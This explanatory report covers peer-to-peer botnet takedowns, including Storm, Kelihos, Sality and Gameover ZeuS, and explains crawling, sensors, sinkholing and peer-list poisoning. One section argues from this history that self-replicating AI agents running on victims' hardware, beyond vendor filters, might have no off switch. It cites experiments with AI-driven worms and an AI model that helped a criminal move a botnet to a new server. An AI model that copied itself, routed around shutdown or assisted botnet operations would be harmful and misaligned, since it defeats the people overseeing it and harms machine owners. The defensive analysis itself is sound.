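# Takedowns of peer-to-peer botnets and what they imply for decentralized AI agents

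## Botnets, command servers and the question about AI agents

A botnet is a network of hijacked computers, or bots, that carry out an operator's orders, usually without their owners noticing. In some botnets every machine fetches its orders from a central server, which defenders can seize. In peer-to-peer botnets the machines pass orders among themselves, so there is no single server to seize, and shutting them down has required other methods from police forces and security companies. Their attempts since the late 2000s, against Storm, Kelihos, ZeroAccess and Gameover ZeuS among others, have had mixed results. Those results now bear on whether anyone could shut down AI agents that run on many computers at once and take orders from no one.

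Botnets vary widely in size. *Host Attack Graph for Botnet Propagation* (2026) puts the largest network in recent takedowns at 19 million bots. In March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany dismantled four botnets that together held more than three million internet-connected devices, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Sality, which first appeared in 2003, had only about 15,000 machines left when defenders cut it off in August 2026.

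Botnet operators make money in several ways. Some steal it directly. Gameover ZeuS captured online-banking logins, and its operators took more than $100 million, Krebs on Security (2014) reported. Others sell access. Ransomware gangs paid the operators of the Qakbot botnet a fee to get into company networks, Courthouse News reported, and the Justice Department later moved to confiscate more than $24 million in virtual assets in its case against Qakbot's alleged leader. Kelihos harvested logins, sent hundreds of millions of spam emails and installed ransomware, according to the Justice Department. Not every botnet earns this much. For its last eight years, Sality mainly spread a program that replaced the cryptocurrency address a victim had copied with one of the operator's own. *Peer Pressure* (2026), from the security company CrowdStrike, estimates that this brought in at least about $150,000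 at the time of the thefts, though the coins' value later peaked at roughly nine times that.

Most of these businesses need a working command channel, the route by which orders reach the bots. The operator uses it to send the bots the text and addresses for a spam run, or the program that a ransomware gang has paid to have delivered.

### The command server and how defenders seize it

The simplest command channel is a server. The malicious program contains the server's address or, more often, its domain name, and each bot contacts the server at intervals to collect orders. This arrangement is easy to build and quick to use, but if the servers go down, every bot loses contact with the operator at once. Wang, Wu and colleagues call this a "weak link" in *Analysis of Peer-to-Peer Botnet Attacks and Defenses*.

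A takedown of such a botnet typically starts with analysts finding the server's address or domain name in a captured copy of the program. Police then seize the server, or its hosting company switches it off. Alternatively, the registry that administers the domain name transfers it to defenders, so that the bots contact a machine the defenders run. This redirection is called sinkholing, and it also shows defenders the internet address of every bot that contacts the sinkhole.

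This leaves the computers infected, but the operator can no longer use them. Defenders settle for that because, as Wang and colleagues point out, most botnets are large and include machines in places where the defenders have no authority, so curing all or most of them is rarely feasible. "Takedown" therefore means an operation that deprives operators of the use of a botnet, whether or not anyone removes the infection.

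### Why operators turned to peer-to-peer designs

*SoK: P2PWNED*, a 2013 survey of peer-to-peer botnets by Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, describes how operators responded to attacks on their command servers. One response was to hide the server behind a domain name that pointed to a constantly changing pool of hijacked machines, a technique known as fast flux. Another was the domain generation algorithm, code that computes a changing list of domains where bots look for orders, so that bots can still receive orders after one domain is seized. The more radical response was to let the bots relay orders themselves.

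The first two variants of Zeus, a family of programs for stealing bank logins, used central servers, and researchers tracked and attacked them extensively. A peer-to-peer variant, later known as Gameover ZeuS, appeared in September 2011, with a design that seemed meant to counter those attacks. Sality had switched to a peer-to-peer design in early 2008, and it lasted until 31 August 2026. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) attributes its long survival to the lack of a central server. *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (Martin, 2026) explains that the usual form of sinkholing did not suit Sality because there was no single server to redirect the bots away from.

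### How a peer-to-peer botnet holds together

Each bot stores a peer list, the addresses of some other bots. A newly infected machine typically starts with a few addresses built into the program and collects more from the bots it reaches. Rossow and colleagues model the network as a directed graph, in which every bot is a point and an arrow runs from bot *u* to bot *v* if *v* is on *u*'s list. Bot *u* can list *v* without *v* listing *u*. The number of arrows leaving a bot is the length of its list, which the software normally caps. Popular bots, those with many arrows arriving, have more influence over what spreads through the network.

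Most bots are non-routable peers, which sit behind a home router or company firewall and can contact other bots but cannot accept connections started from outside. Routable peers can accept them. When Rossow and colleagues crawled Gameover ZeuS in November 2012, requesting the peer list of each bot they found, they collected 63,976 addresses in a day and got replies from 8,306 of them, about 13%. The routable minority carries traffic for the other bots, which must check in with it every 30 minutes in Gameover ZeuS and every 256 seconds in the later version of ZeroAccess.

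Information spreads through these links in one of two ways. Kelihos, ZeroAccess and Gameover ZeuS used gossip, in which each bot contacts its neighbours, takes any information newer than its own, and passes it on. No bot has a special role in this process, and new information eventually reaches every bot.

Storm used a distributed hash table, an index split among the members of a network. Each member has an identification number, and each entry in the index has a key of the same kind. An entry is stored with the members whose numbers are closest to its key, and a search moves from member to member towards them. Storm at first used an existing file-sharing network of this type, Overnet. According to Wang and colleagues, a formula built into the bots combined the date with a number from 0 to 31, which gave 32 keys a day. The operator published entries under those keys, and the bots looked them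 up to find the location of a command server, where they got their orders.

Anyone who learns a peer-to-peer botnet's protocol can join the network and try to give orders. To stop bots from obeying strangers, the operator can digitally sign each order with a secret key. Every bot carries the matching public key and discards any order whose signature is invalid. Defenders can extract the public key from a captured bot, but they cannot use it to forge an order. Kelihos, ZeroAccess and Gameover ZeuS had this protection, but Storm did not.

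Signatures protect a botnet's orders, but they don't prove that each peer is a genuine bot. That would require a central authority to vouch for every peer, which Rossow and colleagues argue conflicts with the network's self-organising design. A defender could therefore join any of these networks and exchange peer lists with its members, but could not command the bots in networks that use signed orders.

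Some operators also built in a fallback channel, a second way for bots to reach them if the first failed. A Kelihos bot that could reach none of its peers contacted a built-in fast-flux domain, which led to another infected machine. Gameover ZeuS bots that had gone a week without an update tried a set of fixed addresses, then used a domain generation algorithm that produced 1,000 domains a week.

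### Only one of the four did without servers

Some peer-to-peer botnets still used central servers, although Rossow and colleagues write in their introduction that exchanging orders between bots eliminates the need for them. Of the eight botnet families they classify, only Nugache (an early case from 2006), Sality and ZeroAccess were purely peer-to-peer. Storm, Kelihos and Gameover ZeuS were hybrids, which kept some central servers behind the peer network, for instance to collect stolen data. The table gives the survey's findings for the four botnets.

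| Botnet | First seen | Design | How information spread | Signed orders | Fallback channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | January 2007 | Hybrid | Distributed hash table | No | None |
| ZeroAccess | Mid-2009 | Purely peer-to-peer | Gossip | Yes | None |
| Kelihos | Late 2010 | Hybrid | Gossip | Yes | Fast-flux domain |
| Gameover ZeuS | September 2011 | Hybrid | Gossip | Yes | Fixed addresses, then generated domains |

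("Hybrid" has a second meaning in this literature. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) applies it to botnets that divide their bots into those that accept incoming connections and those that block them, which by itself implies nothing about central servers.)

A hybrid botnet was harder to disable through its servers than a botnet with a lone command server. Shutting the servers down usually had minimal effect, according to Rossow and colleagues, because the operator could use the peer network to point the bots to new ones. But if three of the four botnets had servers as well as peers, a takedown of one of those three is not necessarily evidence about networks that have no centre.

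### Four tests for a chokepoint

A botnet's single command server is the standard example of a chokepoint. Applying the idea beyond botnets requires a stricter definition than "weak spot". Here, a chokepoint is something that the whole population depends on, that exists in small numbers, that defenders can reach, and that is slow to replace.

An ordinary command server easily passes the first two tests. Every bot gets its orders there, and Wang and colleagues describe it as one or a few clearly defined machines. Whether defenders can reach it depends on where the server and its domain name are and on who will cooperate, but they often can. In the Sality operation, authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against domains linked to the botnet, according to the Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

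The fourth test needs more care, because a server is quick to replace. Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* describes a lone criminal who used an AI model to move a live botnet to a new command server in six minutes, doing about 11% of the work himself. But he still controlled his bots at the time. If police have already seized an operator's only server and domain, he can rent another machine just as fast, but the bots still have the old address and he has no way to send them the new one, so he has to infect machines all over again. Re-establishing contact is the slow part, so a command server passes the fourth test only if defenders take every route to the bots before the operator can use one to announce a move.

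### The argument about AI agents

A self-directed agent is an AI system that chooses its own next steps towards a goal and keeps working without further orders. Suppose that many such agents are running on computers scattered across the internet, and that someone wants to stop them with the methods that worked on botnets. The argument that this would fail has three premises:

1. Botnet takedowns worked by cutting or capturing the operator's command channel.
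2. A self-directed agent keeps working when it is cut off.
3. Nothing else that such agents depend on passes the four tests for a chokepoint.

Therefore, these takedown methods would not stop them. Other methods might work, such as finding and cleaning the machines one by one.

The first premise is a historical claim, and people who carried out takedowns have described their work in similar terms. According to CrowdStrike, the Sality operation left the criminal behind the botnet unable to communicate with the infected machines, although malware already on them stayed active. One of two experts interviewed about Gameover ZeuS told Krebs on Security that its operators could no longer send out updates or control the botnet.

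The evidence for the second premise comes from experiments. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) tested a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, in which an AI model chose how to attack each target. The individual attacks were fragile, but the network of copies had no single point of failure, so the surviving copies could keep returning to difficult targets until an attempt succeeded. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) concludes more generally that once an agent has left the infrastructure it started on and begun to copy itself, there is "no single off switch". The paper also concedes that current systems may not yet have any lasting motivation to do this on their own initiative. These experiments are also some way from a real outbreak. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026)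 notes that tests by the AI company Anthropic, which used cheap television boxes, did not demonstrate a fully autonomous AI worm in the wild.

The third premise is often expressed as the claim that there is no plug to pull. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), companies can turn off individual servers, but the strongest AI systems run across many. The most obvious way to shut off an agent is through the company that supplies its model, which can refuse service to an account that misbehaves. Researchers at CleverHans built an AI worm that doesn't depend on such a company. It runs its model on its victims' own hardware, so a vendor's refusals, content filters and rate limits don't affect it.

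This premise is that nothing the agents need is at once universal, scarce, within reach and slow to replace. It is the most vulnerable of the three because a single counterexample would refute it.

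## How defenders attack a peer-to-peer botnet

The argument's first premise is that takedowns worked by cutting or capturing the operator's command channel. In a peer-to-peer botnet, that channel runs through the peer lists, so defenders attack the lists. They join the network posing as bots, identify the machines in it, and replace the addresses stored on those machines with ones they choose.

Rossow and colleagues describe these attacks using their graph, in which bots are points and peer-list entries are arrows. Every attack on the lists is made up of insertions, deletions, or both. An insertion adds an arrow, as when a bot puts a new address on its list, and a deletion removes one. Overwriting an entry is a deletion followed by an insertion. Bots routinely perform both operations, dropping peers that no longer answer and adding new ones, and the defender tries to cause the particular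 changes that help him.

Two combinations of these operations matter most. In peer injection, a defender gets a machine onto the peer list of at least one bot. Until then, the machine cannot influence the network's structure, however many bots the defender knows about. In peer-list destruction, the defender deletes a bot's entries or replaces them with useless ones, such as the address of a machine that is switched off or cannot accept incoming connections.

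Both rely on two weaknesses that Rossow and colleagues consider inherent in these networks. Bots have to cooperate, since a bot that refused all requests and new addresses would soon drop out of the network. They also cannot reliably authenticate one another, so anyone who can use the protocol can take part. An analyst at the security company Symantec worked out the Sality botnet's message format from the malicious program, then wrote a rogue client to join the botnet and estimate its size.

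### Counting bots with crawlers and sensors

Defenders first need to know which machines to attack. They find them with a crawler, a program that starts with a few known addresses, usually from a captured copy of the malware, and requests a peer list from each. It then contacts the addresses on those lists, repeating the process until a full pass finds no new addresses, and maps which machines list which others as peers.

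A crawler's map of the botnet is incomplete because only routable peers can reply, and a bot that no other bot lists will never appear. Rossow and colleagues' crawlers could not reach 60% to 87% of the addresses they collected, so they could not confirm that those addresses belonged to real bots. The network also changes during the crawl, and some operators made crawling slower. Gameover ZeuS bots, for example, blocked any address that contacted them too often.

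A sensor is a planted peer that waits for bots to contact it. Bots regularly check whether the peers on their lists are still online, so a sensor on many lists receives messages from many bots, including those behind routers and firewalls. When a firewalled bot opens a connection, the sensor can sometimes send a request back through it to test whether the bot is genuine. In the newer version of ZeroAccess, 98% of the peers that contacted the sensor passed this test. Wong, Manickam and Al-Shareeda (2022) point out in *Review of Advanced Monitoring Mechanisms in Peer-to-Peer (P2P) Botnets* that sensors take time to get onto many bots' lists and don't reveal the links between other bots. Defenders who want to map the botnet as well as count its bots therefore need a crawler too.

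Rossow and colleagues compared the two methods over 24 hours in November 2012, three weeks after planting their sensors. The table gives the number of internet addresses each method recorded.

| Botnet | Crawler, all addresses | Crawler, addresses that replied | Sensor | Sensor count ÷ crawler count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gameover ZeuS | 63,976 | 8,306 | 193,495 | 3.0 |
| Sality version 3 | 22,351 | 8,244 | 912,090 | 40.8 |
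| Sality version 4 | 2,113 | 846 | 95,809 | 45.3 |
| ZeroAccess version 2 (largest of four networks) | 350,436 | 88,804 | 443,039 | 1.3 |

The size of the gap depends mostly on what the bots put on their lists. ZeroAccess bots stored any address they received, routable or not, so the crawler found most of the population. Sality bots passed on only routable peers, and only one per request. A crawler alone would have missed more than 97% of the Sality addresses that the sensor recorded.

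### Why addresses are not machines

A single infected machine can appear several times in a day's count of addresses, because many internet providers give a customer a new address at each reconnection and a laptop gets a different one on every network it joins. The count also misses machines when several infected computers in an office share one public address.

Rossow and colleagues could measure the difference between the number of addresses and the number of bots for Gameover ZeuS, because each bot had an identifier derived from the computer's name and hard drive. Over the 24 hours, the sensor recorded 193,495 addresses but only about 140,000 identifiers, so counting addresses overstated the number of bots by roughly 38%. On average, 19% of identifiers appeared at more than one address within a day. Sality and ZeroAccess bots didn't normally reveal identifiers, so the researchers could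 count only their addresses.

The error grows over longer periods. The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026) gives figures from the European police agency Europol of more than 11 million addresses linked to Sality in total and up to one million infected machines at its peak. Kapko reported the larger figure as 11 million infected devices. Sality may have infected well over one million machines in total, since machines came and went for 23 years, but a count of addresses cannot establish the number.

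### Poisoning, sinkholing and partitioning

Poisoning means feeding false information into the network, including false peer-list entries, forged orders where the botnet accepts them, and malformed messages that stop a bot from working. Sinkholing and partitioning are results that defenders can aim for, generally by poisoning peer lists.

Defenders partition a botnet by removing every link between two groups of bots, so that an order released in one group cannot reach the other. In the extreme case, every bot is isolated, with no routable address in its peer list.

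Sinkholing leaves the bots connected, but only to the defenders. It is complete when every live bot lists at least one sinkhole and no other routable peer. In symbols, let S be the set of sinkholes, V<sub>r</sub> the set of routable peers and E<sub>v</sub> the peer list of bot v. Then for every live bot v:

- some sinkhole s in S is on E<sub>v</sub>, and
- any entry on E<sub>v</sub> that is not a sinkhole leads to a machine outside V<sub>r</sub>.

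The condition allows dead addresses to remain on a list because they are useless to the operator. Rossow and colleagues observe that a successful attack of this kind turns the peer-to-peer network into a centralised one, with the sinkholes at its centre.

### A worked example with eight bots

A small example botnet has eight bots, A to H, each with three entries on its peer list. A to D are routable, but E to H sit behind routers and are not. The lists contain only routable peers, so all 24 entries point to A, B, C or D. At each check-in, a bot contacts the peers on its list and copies any order newer than its own. As a fallback, a bot that has gone a week without a new order looks up a web domain the operator owns and downloads a fresh peer list.

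The defenders run one sinkhole, S. A dash in the table stands for a dead address.

| Bot | At the start | Sinkhole announced | Bots isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | S, C, D | S, –, – |
| B | A, C, D | S, C, D | S, –, – |
| C | A, B, D | S, B, D | S, –, – |
| D | A, B, C | S, B, C | S, –, – |
| E | A, B, C | S, B, C | S, –, – |
| F | B, C, D | S, C, D | S, –, – |
| G | A, C, D | S, C, D | S, –, – |
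| H | A, B, D | S, B, D | S, –, – |

At the start, the operator gives an order to C. Six bots have C on their peer lists and copy the order at their next check-in. H does not have C on its list, but gets the order one round later from A, B or D.

The defenders then announce S to A, B, C and D, and each replaces one entry with it. The defenders cannot contact the other four bots, but those four receive S when they ask their peers for new addresses, and each also replaces one entry. Eight of the 24 entries now lead to the sinkhole, but an order the operator gives to C still reaches every bot in two rounds.

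The defenders then replace the other 16 entries. They overwrite the ones on A, B, C and D directly. When E, F, G and H check in with S, it sends them dead addresses, which they store in place of their remaining genuine peers. An order given to C now stays on C because no other bot contacts it.

If the operator has kept the addresses of A, B, C and D, he can contact them directly and undo the overwriting, so the defenders have to keep repeating it. He can't contact the bots behind routers this way. If the defenders had missed one entry, such as H's entry for D, he could send orders to H through D, but he still couldn't reach E, F or G.

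The fallback domain is a much more valuable link. The sinkhole cannot produce a validly signed order, so after a week without one, the bots look up the domain. The operator only has to post a list of genuine peers there. Every bot downloads it, including the four behind routers, because here the bots make the contact. This restores their peer lists to their original state, and the operator regains control of the whole network without reinfecting any machine.

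### What the attack takes in practice

Rossow and colleagues divide a real sinkholing attack into the same stages: announcing the sinkhole, isolating the bots and blocking the fallback.

How easily a defender can get a sinkhole onto the bots' peer lists depends on how the bots choose peers. Some botnets prefer the most recently active peers, which helps a defender who can announce a sinkhole repeatedly. Bots may also remove a sinkhole after listing it. Gameover ZeuS bots checked that their peers still responded properly, so a sinkhole had to implement the full protocol to stay listed.

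Defenders need speed as well as access to isolate bots. In Kelihos, one exchange could replace a bot's entire peer list, but in Gameover ZeuS a single reply could update at most ten entries. Meanwhile, bots that the defenders have not yet reached keep exchanging genuine addresses. Wong and colleagues describe the aim as bringing down all the nodes at once, since even a few left behind might allow a botnet to recover.

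Defenders can disable a fallback channel or keep the bots from turning to it, depending on what triggers the fallback. Against Kelihos, sinkholes that kept answering the bots were enough. Gameover ZeuS bots needed a signed update every week, which defenders could not supply, and Rossow and colleagues concluded that sinkholing would work only temporarily if the fallback channels remained intact.

### Why defenders usually prefer sinkholing

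One clear advantage of partitioning over sinkholing is that it leaves the operator nothing comparable to attack. A sinkhole stands out because far more bots contact it than contact an ordinary peer, and an operator who identifies it can attack it. Sality's operator may have done this. *SALITY 2003* (Kleissner, 2015) reports four floods of junk traffic, the largest at 120 gigabits per second, against Virus Tracker, a service that monitored infections through sinkholes. Kleissner suspected Sality's operator, but his evidence was thin. In the two attacks for which he showed traffic records, one of the attacking machines was a known Sality infection.

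But partitioning a botnet also cuts defenders off from it. In the example, replacing S with a third dead address on every list would isolate the bots just as thoroughly, but nobody would receive any contact from E, F, G or H. The defenders could not adjust the attack if something went wrong, and would not know whom to warn. A sinkhole logs which addresses contact it and when, and an internet provider can match those records to its customers. According to the Justice Department, the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation worked with providers and national response teams after the Sality operation to identify infections and help notify victims.

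Rossow and colleagues treat partitioning as a last resort, and they tested it only on single bots. They isolated a bot in every botnet they tried. Non-routable bots can stay isolated indefinitely if the botnet has no fallback. Routable bots soon recovered because other bots still had them on their lists, contacted them and supplied new addresses. A botnet therefore tends to recover from a partial attack, and partitioning would have to reach almost the whole network to last.

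### Signed orders and unsigned addresses

All four botnet families that Rossow and colleagues found active in 2012 used signed commands, so defenders could not issue their own. But the entries in a bot's peer list were unsigned, because bots collected them from one another without the operator's involvement. Defenders could therefore change where the bots went for instructions. Encrypting the traffic did not prevent this, because analysts could recover the encryption methods and keys from a captured bot.

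Sality's bots received signed orders and unsigned peer addresses in separate types of message. The orders were lists of web addresses from which the bots downloaded further programs. Each list had a number and a signature, and a bot installed it only if the signature was valid and the number was higher than that of the list it already had (Falliere, 2011, *Sality*). The numbering stopped anyone from replaying an old list. Gameover ZeuS lacked this protection, so defenders could in principle replay its old orders, though not write new ones.

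Even the signed part had a gap. Kleissner noted that the signature covered the list of web addresses but not the programs stored at them. Anyone who controlled one of those sites could have replaced the program with a removal tool. But many were legitimate websites that Sality's operator had hacked, and defenders would have had to take them over too. The tool would also have run on other people's computers without their permission. Rossow and colleagues write that security researchers at the time considered remote disinfection unethical because it might damage the machines.

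### Sality: reputation scores and the 2026 takedown

Sality was hard to sinkhole because each bot kept a score for every peer on its list, which Falliere calls the "goodcount". Every 40 minutes, a bot contacted every peer on its list, raised the score of those that answered correctly and lowered the score of those that did not. It discarded peers with bad scores. Bots never exchanged scores, so a defender could not ruin a genuine peer's reputation with false reports. A list could hold up to 1,000 peers, and a bot shared only one at a time.

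Sality's scores did not authenticate anyone, so a sinkhole that followed the protocol could earn a good one. Rossow and colleagues' sinkholes did, and bots then spread the sinkholes' addresses to many machines behind routers. Genuine peers were difficult to remove from the bots' peer lists because Sality allowed only low-scoring entries to be overwritten. The researchers found a flaw that let them make an entry useless by changing its port number, but it worked only on routable bots. They concluded that Sality was extremely resilient to sinkholing, even though it had no fallback channel.

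It lasted another thirteen years but shrank. Kleissner's figures for its two networks combined fell from 507,692 peers in July 2014 to 320,652 in September 2015. Most antivirus programs could detect it, and Microsoft's removal tool, delivered through Windows updates, deleted it. In August 2026, CrowdStrike and its partners sinkholed roughly 15,000 machines, about 1.5% of Europol's figure for the botnet's peak.

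CrowdStrike's researchers attacked through the 40-minute check that kept the scores up to date, invalidating the entries for genuine peers and putting sinkholes in their place. They started with the routable bots, known as super peers, which relayed orders to the others. Bots behind firewalls lost their remaining genuine entries when they next contacted a sinkhole. Meanwhile, the authorities took down the web addresses in the latest orders so that bots that already had the orders could not keep downloading programs from those addresses.

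The operator had no easy way to fix the protocol's weaknesses. Sality spread by attaching itself to program files, and according to CrowdStrike, a new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files, splitting the botnet. Despite these weaknesses, Tillmann Werner of CrowdStrike, who co-wrote the 2013 survey, told Reuters that this was the most complex botnet takeover the company had carried out, as Martin reported.

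Sality had no command server, yet its super peers came close to passing the four tests for a chokepoint. Bots behind routers could not get new orders without them. They were also few, with Kleissner's crawler classing only 217 of the 320,652 peers in 2015 as super peers. Super peers were by definition directly reachable, so defenders could contact them. Replacing one took time, because the new super peer had to build up a score and spread through peer lists one exchange at a time, but any newly infected machine with an open connection could eventually become one.

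The takedown is weaker evidence that defenders could have disabled Sality at its full size. With 15,000 machines, they had far fewer peer lists to change than they would have had in 2012, when a sensor recorded more than 900,000 addresses in a day. It is also unclear whether the takedown will last. Kapko reported CrowdStrike's view that the botnet could not be recovered, while Martin noted that the operator remained at large and might try to rebuild it.

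The operator might recover from the sinkholing through the programs that Sality had already installed, which the takedown left running. Rossow and colleagues had warned of this possibility, and Falliere found that these programs usually reported to their own central servers. The infection may also continue to spread. In the versions that Falliere examined, a bot stopped infecting files only when its peer list was empty, and CrowdStrike filled the emptied lists with sinkholes. If the last versions behaved the same way, new copies will still appear, but those made on a sinkholed machine will start with the sinkholes' addresses.

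## Storm and Kelihos: poisoning the peer list

Sality's reputation scores made it hard to remove genuine peers from its bots' lists. Storm and Kelihos had no such defence, and researchers found ways to disrupt both. Nobody used those methods to shut Storm down, and it faded out in 2008 for other reasons. Defenders did use peer-list poisoning against Kelihos. They captured four versions of the botnet between 2011 and 2017, and it came back after each of the first three.

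### How Storm's bots found their orders

Storm spread by email. *Measurements and Mitigation of Peer-to-Peer-based Botnets* (Holz, Steiner and colleagues, 2008) traces it to a New Year's greeting of 29 December 2006 with the malicious program attached. Later messages, such as fake greeting cards, linked to websites that tried to infect the visitor's computer. At times Storm sent more than 10% of the spam that reached the researchers' trap addresses.

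*Inside the Storm* (Stewart, 2008) describes the botnet as having five layers. The operator's web server was at the top, hidden behind two layers of proxies, which are machines that pass on traffic for others. Infected machines with public addresses were below the proxies and acted as relays. Infected machines behind home routers and firewalls made up the bottom layer and sent the spam. They used the peer-to-peer network only to find a relay, and their orders then came down through the proxies.

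A bot found a relay in four steps:

1. It set its clock by an internet time service, so that all bots agreed on the date.
2. It used its built-in formula to compute one of the day's 32 keys from the date and a random number.
3. It asked three members of the network for members closer to that key, put the same question to the ones they named, and went on until the answers got no closer.
4. It searched those members for entries stored under the key, worked out a relay's address from what it found, and connected.

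In this network, the distance between two identification numbers is the binary number that has a 1 wherever their bits differ and a 0 wherever they agree. For example, the distance between 1011 and 0111 is 1100, or 12, and the distance between 1011 and 1010 is 0001, or 1.

The relays used the same index to join the botnet. A newly infected machine with a public address published an entry under a key for the current date. One of the proxies found the entry and sent the machine a list of proxies it could pass traffic to. The new relay then published its address under the keys that the spam-sending machines looked up, which were for a date 1,900 years earlier.

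In October 2007, newer versions of Storm moved from Overnet to a private copy of the network, which Holz and colleagues call Stormnet. Bots there scrambled every message with a fixed key. Stewart presents the change as a response to the researchers who had been filling Overnet with fake peers. The change did little to keep them out because every copy of the bot contained the key.

### Predicting the keys and counting the bots

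Every bot had to compute the day's keys, so anyone with a copy of the bot could compute them too. Holz and colleagues first found the formula in the bot's code. They also found a method that would still work if the operator changed the formula. They ran the bot on a closely monitored Windows machine, recorded the key it searched for, and restored the machine to its original state. By repeating this, they could collect all 32 of a version's keys each day with one machine. Setting the machine's clock forward gave them the keys for future dates.

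To observe the network, researchers wrote a crawler that could find all its members in 20 to 40 seconds. They then added 2<sup>24</sup> (about 16.8 million) fake peers, all run from one computer. Real peers stored the fake peers' addresses. When a search reached a fake peer, the fake peer replied with the addresses of other fakes closer to the key, so the search ended at the researchers' computer. This let them record what bots across the network were publishing and looking up.

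On Overnet, the method gave only a range for the number of bots. Between 45,000 and 80,000 members were online at any time, but many were ordinary file-sharers. Only 5,000 to 6,000 members a day published entries in Storm's characteristic format, but not every bot published. Stormnet was easier to measure because every member was a bot. From December 2007 to early February 2008, between 5,000 and 40,000 bots were online at once, with a sharp rise after a wave of infections over Christmas and New Year.

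### Surrounding a key, then flooding it

Holz and colleagues tried two ways to keep bots from finding the entries they needed. The first, an eclipse attack, surrounds a key with fake peers whose numbers are closer to it than any real peer's. Searches for the key should then end at the fake peers, which can withhold the genuine entries.

The eclipse attack failed because Overnet stored each entry with twenty members, not necessarily the ones closest to the key, so genuine copies survived beyond the fake members surrounding the key. Rossow and colleagues later wrote that Holz's team had used an eclipse attack to keep bots from their servers, but Holz's team concluded in the original paper that the attack could not be used against Storm.

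The second method was to flood one of Storm's keys with false entries. The researchers published a very large number of them, sending them to every member whose number began with the same four bits as the key. Each round took about five seconds and reached about 2,200 members, of which about 400 accepted the entries. A normal search stops once it has enough results, so searches for the key filled up with false entries before they reached the genuine ones, which almost disappeared from the results within minutes.

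They returned when the flooding stopped. Even during the attack, a search that asked every member of the network could find them, so the operator might have defeated the attack by changing how bots searched. Holz and colleagues concluded that flooding all the keys they had identified would disrupt the botnet, but their published test covered only one key, and Storm's versions were using roughly 1,000 keys a day on Overnet.

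### Commanding Storm's bots in a laboratory

Storm's unsigned orders left it open to a more direct attack. In *Stormfucker*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress in Berlin, Wicherski, Werner and colleagues (2008) demonstrated how to take command of the bots. According to a Heise Security report quoted in *The end of Storm?* on Granneman's blog, their program joined the peer-to-peer network in a way that made bots looking for a server reliably reach it. The program then sent the bots to the researchers' server, which could order them to download and run any program. The team wrote a program that removed Storm.

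Storm had a check at this point, but it authenticated only the bot, not the server. According to Holz and colleagues, the server sent the bot a four-byte number, and the bot proved its identity by combining that number with a fixed secret.

The researchers tested their system only on sealed laboratory networks, as Virus Bulletin's *Researchers crack into Storm botnet* (2009) confirms. Using it on victims' computers could have led to up to two years in prison under German law, and to claims for damages if the removal program broke something. Storm had already stopped sending spam more than three months before they gave their talk on 29 December 2008.

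### How Storm ended

Microsoft did more measurable damage to Storm by cleaning infected machines. On 11 September 2007 it added Storm to its Malicious Software Removal Tool, which it sends to Windows users every month. Microsoft's *Storm Drain* reports that the tool removed Storm from 274,372 machines in a week, about 91,000 of them on the first day. Storm's operators released a new version immediately. Data from an outside researcher showed that on the first day the botnet lost about a fifth of its capacity to flood websites with traffic, but it lost no more after that. Microsoft expected the botnet to regain its strength slowly.

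By the end of 2007 the tool had cleaned more than 526,000 machines, and a Microsoft security architect said the operators had given up. *Microsoft didn't crush Storm, counter researchers* (Keizer, 2008) reports that two Trend Micro researchers disputed this. They put the reduction at 20% to 25% and argued that the operators had chosen to shrink Storm while they moved into other botnets. Microsoft conceded that the operators were probably making money with some other botnet. Storm was still recruiting machines in May 2008, so Microsoft's announcement was at least premature.

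*The end of Storm*, a post on Granneman's blog, quotes a Washington Post report that three of Storm's four control servers were at Atrivo, a Californian hosting company with many criminal customers. Atrivo lost its last internet connection on 21 September 2008. Storm's final spam run was on 18 September, so the loss of that connection cannot be why the spam stopped. But four other providers had cut Atrivo off in the preceding weeks, and Storm's operators may have expected the shutdown. Stewart told the Post that it was impossible to know whether the shutdown had disrupted Storm or its authors had decided to move on. At least 30,000 machines were still infected.

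Storm's successor, Waledac, sent a mass of spam in Christmas week. Stewart (2009) writes that it was apparently Storm rewritten from scratch, with many of the same techniques, and estimates that it had 10,000 bots by mid-January. He adds that Storm's peer-to-peer design had made it impossible to take over the whole botnet at once. A new version of Storm appeared in April 2010 with no peer list. Leder (2010), in *A Breeze of Storm*, found that it got its orders from web servers instead.

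Storm therefore does little to support the argument's first premise, that takedowns worked by cutting or capturing the command channel. Cleaning infected computers reduced the number of bots, and the operators seem to have abandoned the rest. The researchers' attacks on the command channel were promising, but nobody completed them.

### Why Kelihos was easy to poison

Microsoft took control of Waledac in early 2010, and Kelihos appeared late that year with large parts of Waledac's code and a layered design. Kaspersky Lab, which called the botnet Hlux, found that spam-sending machines requested jobs from relays, which were infected machines with public addresses. The relays passed these requests to one of about six controllers, probably run by the gang itself. The controllers never appeared on any peer list, so poisoning the lists could not remove them, but it could stop the bots from reaching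 them.

Each entry on a peer list recorded when that peer had last been active, and bots preferred the most recent entries. A defender could therefore get a sinkhole onto a list by giving it a fresh timestamp. Bots also accepted lists they had not requested, with up to 250 entries, which is why one exchange could replace a bot's whole list. (Kaspersky Lab puts the capacity of a list in the first version at 500, so a full one may have needed two.)

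The bots then spread the false entries themselves. Each contacted its neighbours every ten minutes, and whenever it connected to a relay, the two exchanged up to 250 addresses. This helped defenders, who could contact few of the bots directly. In November 2012, Rossow and colleagues' crawler found 15,017 Kelihos addresses, but only 1,877 of them replied.

### September 2011: the first version

Microsoft and Kaspersky Lab split the work of the first takedown. On 22 September 2011, Microsoft asked a federal court in Virginia for a temporary restraining order without first notifying the defendants. The court granted it, and Microsoft reported that the order let it cut the known connections between the gang and its bots. Microsoft also had the fallback domains taken out of service. In seven months of monitoring, Kaspersky Lab had never seen its test bot try those domains, because at least one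 peer had always been available. Without the domains, the bots had no second route to the gang if the sinkhole failed.

On 26 September, Kaspersky Lab began to spread the address of its sinkhole, which soon became the most common address in the botnet. It also distributed a false list of job servers, so bots stopped requesting commands from the controllers. Within days, Kaspersky had counted 49,007 IP addresses. Microsoft estimated that the botnet contained about 41,000 computers.

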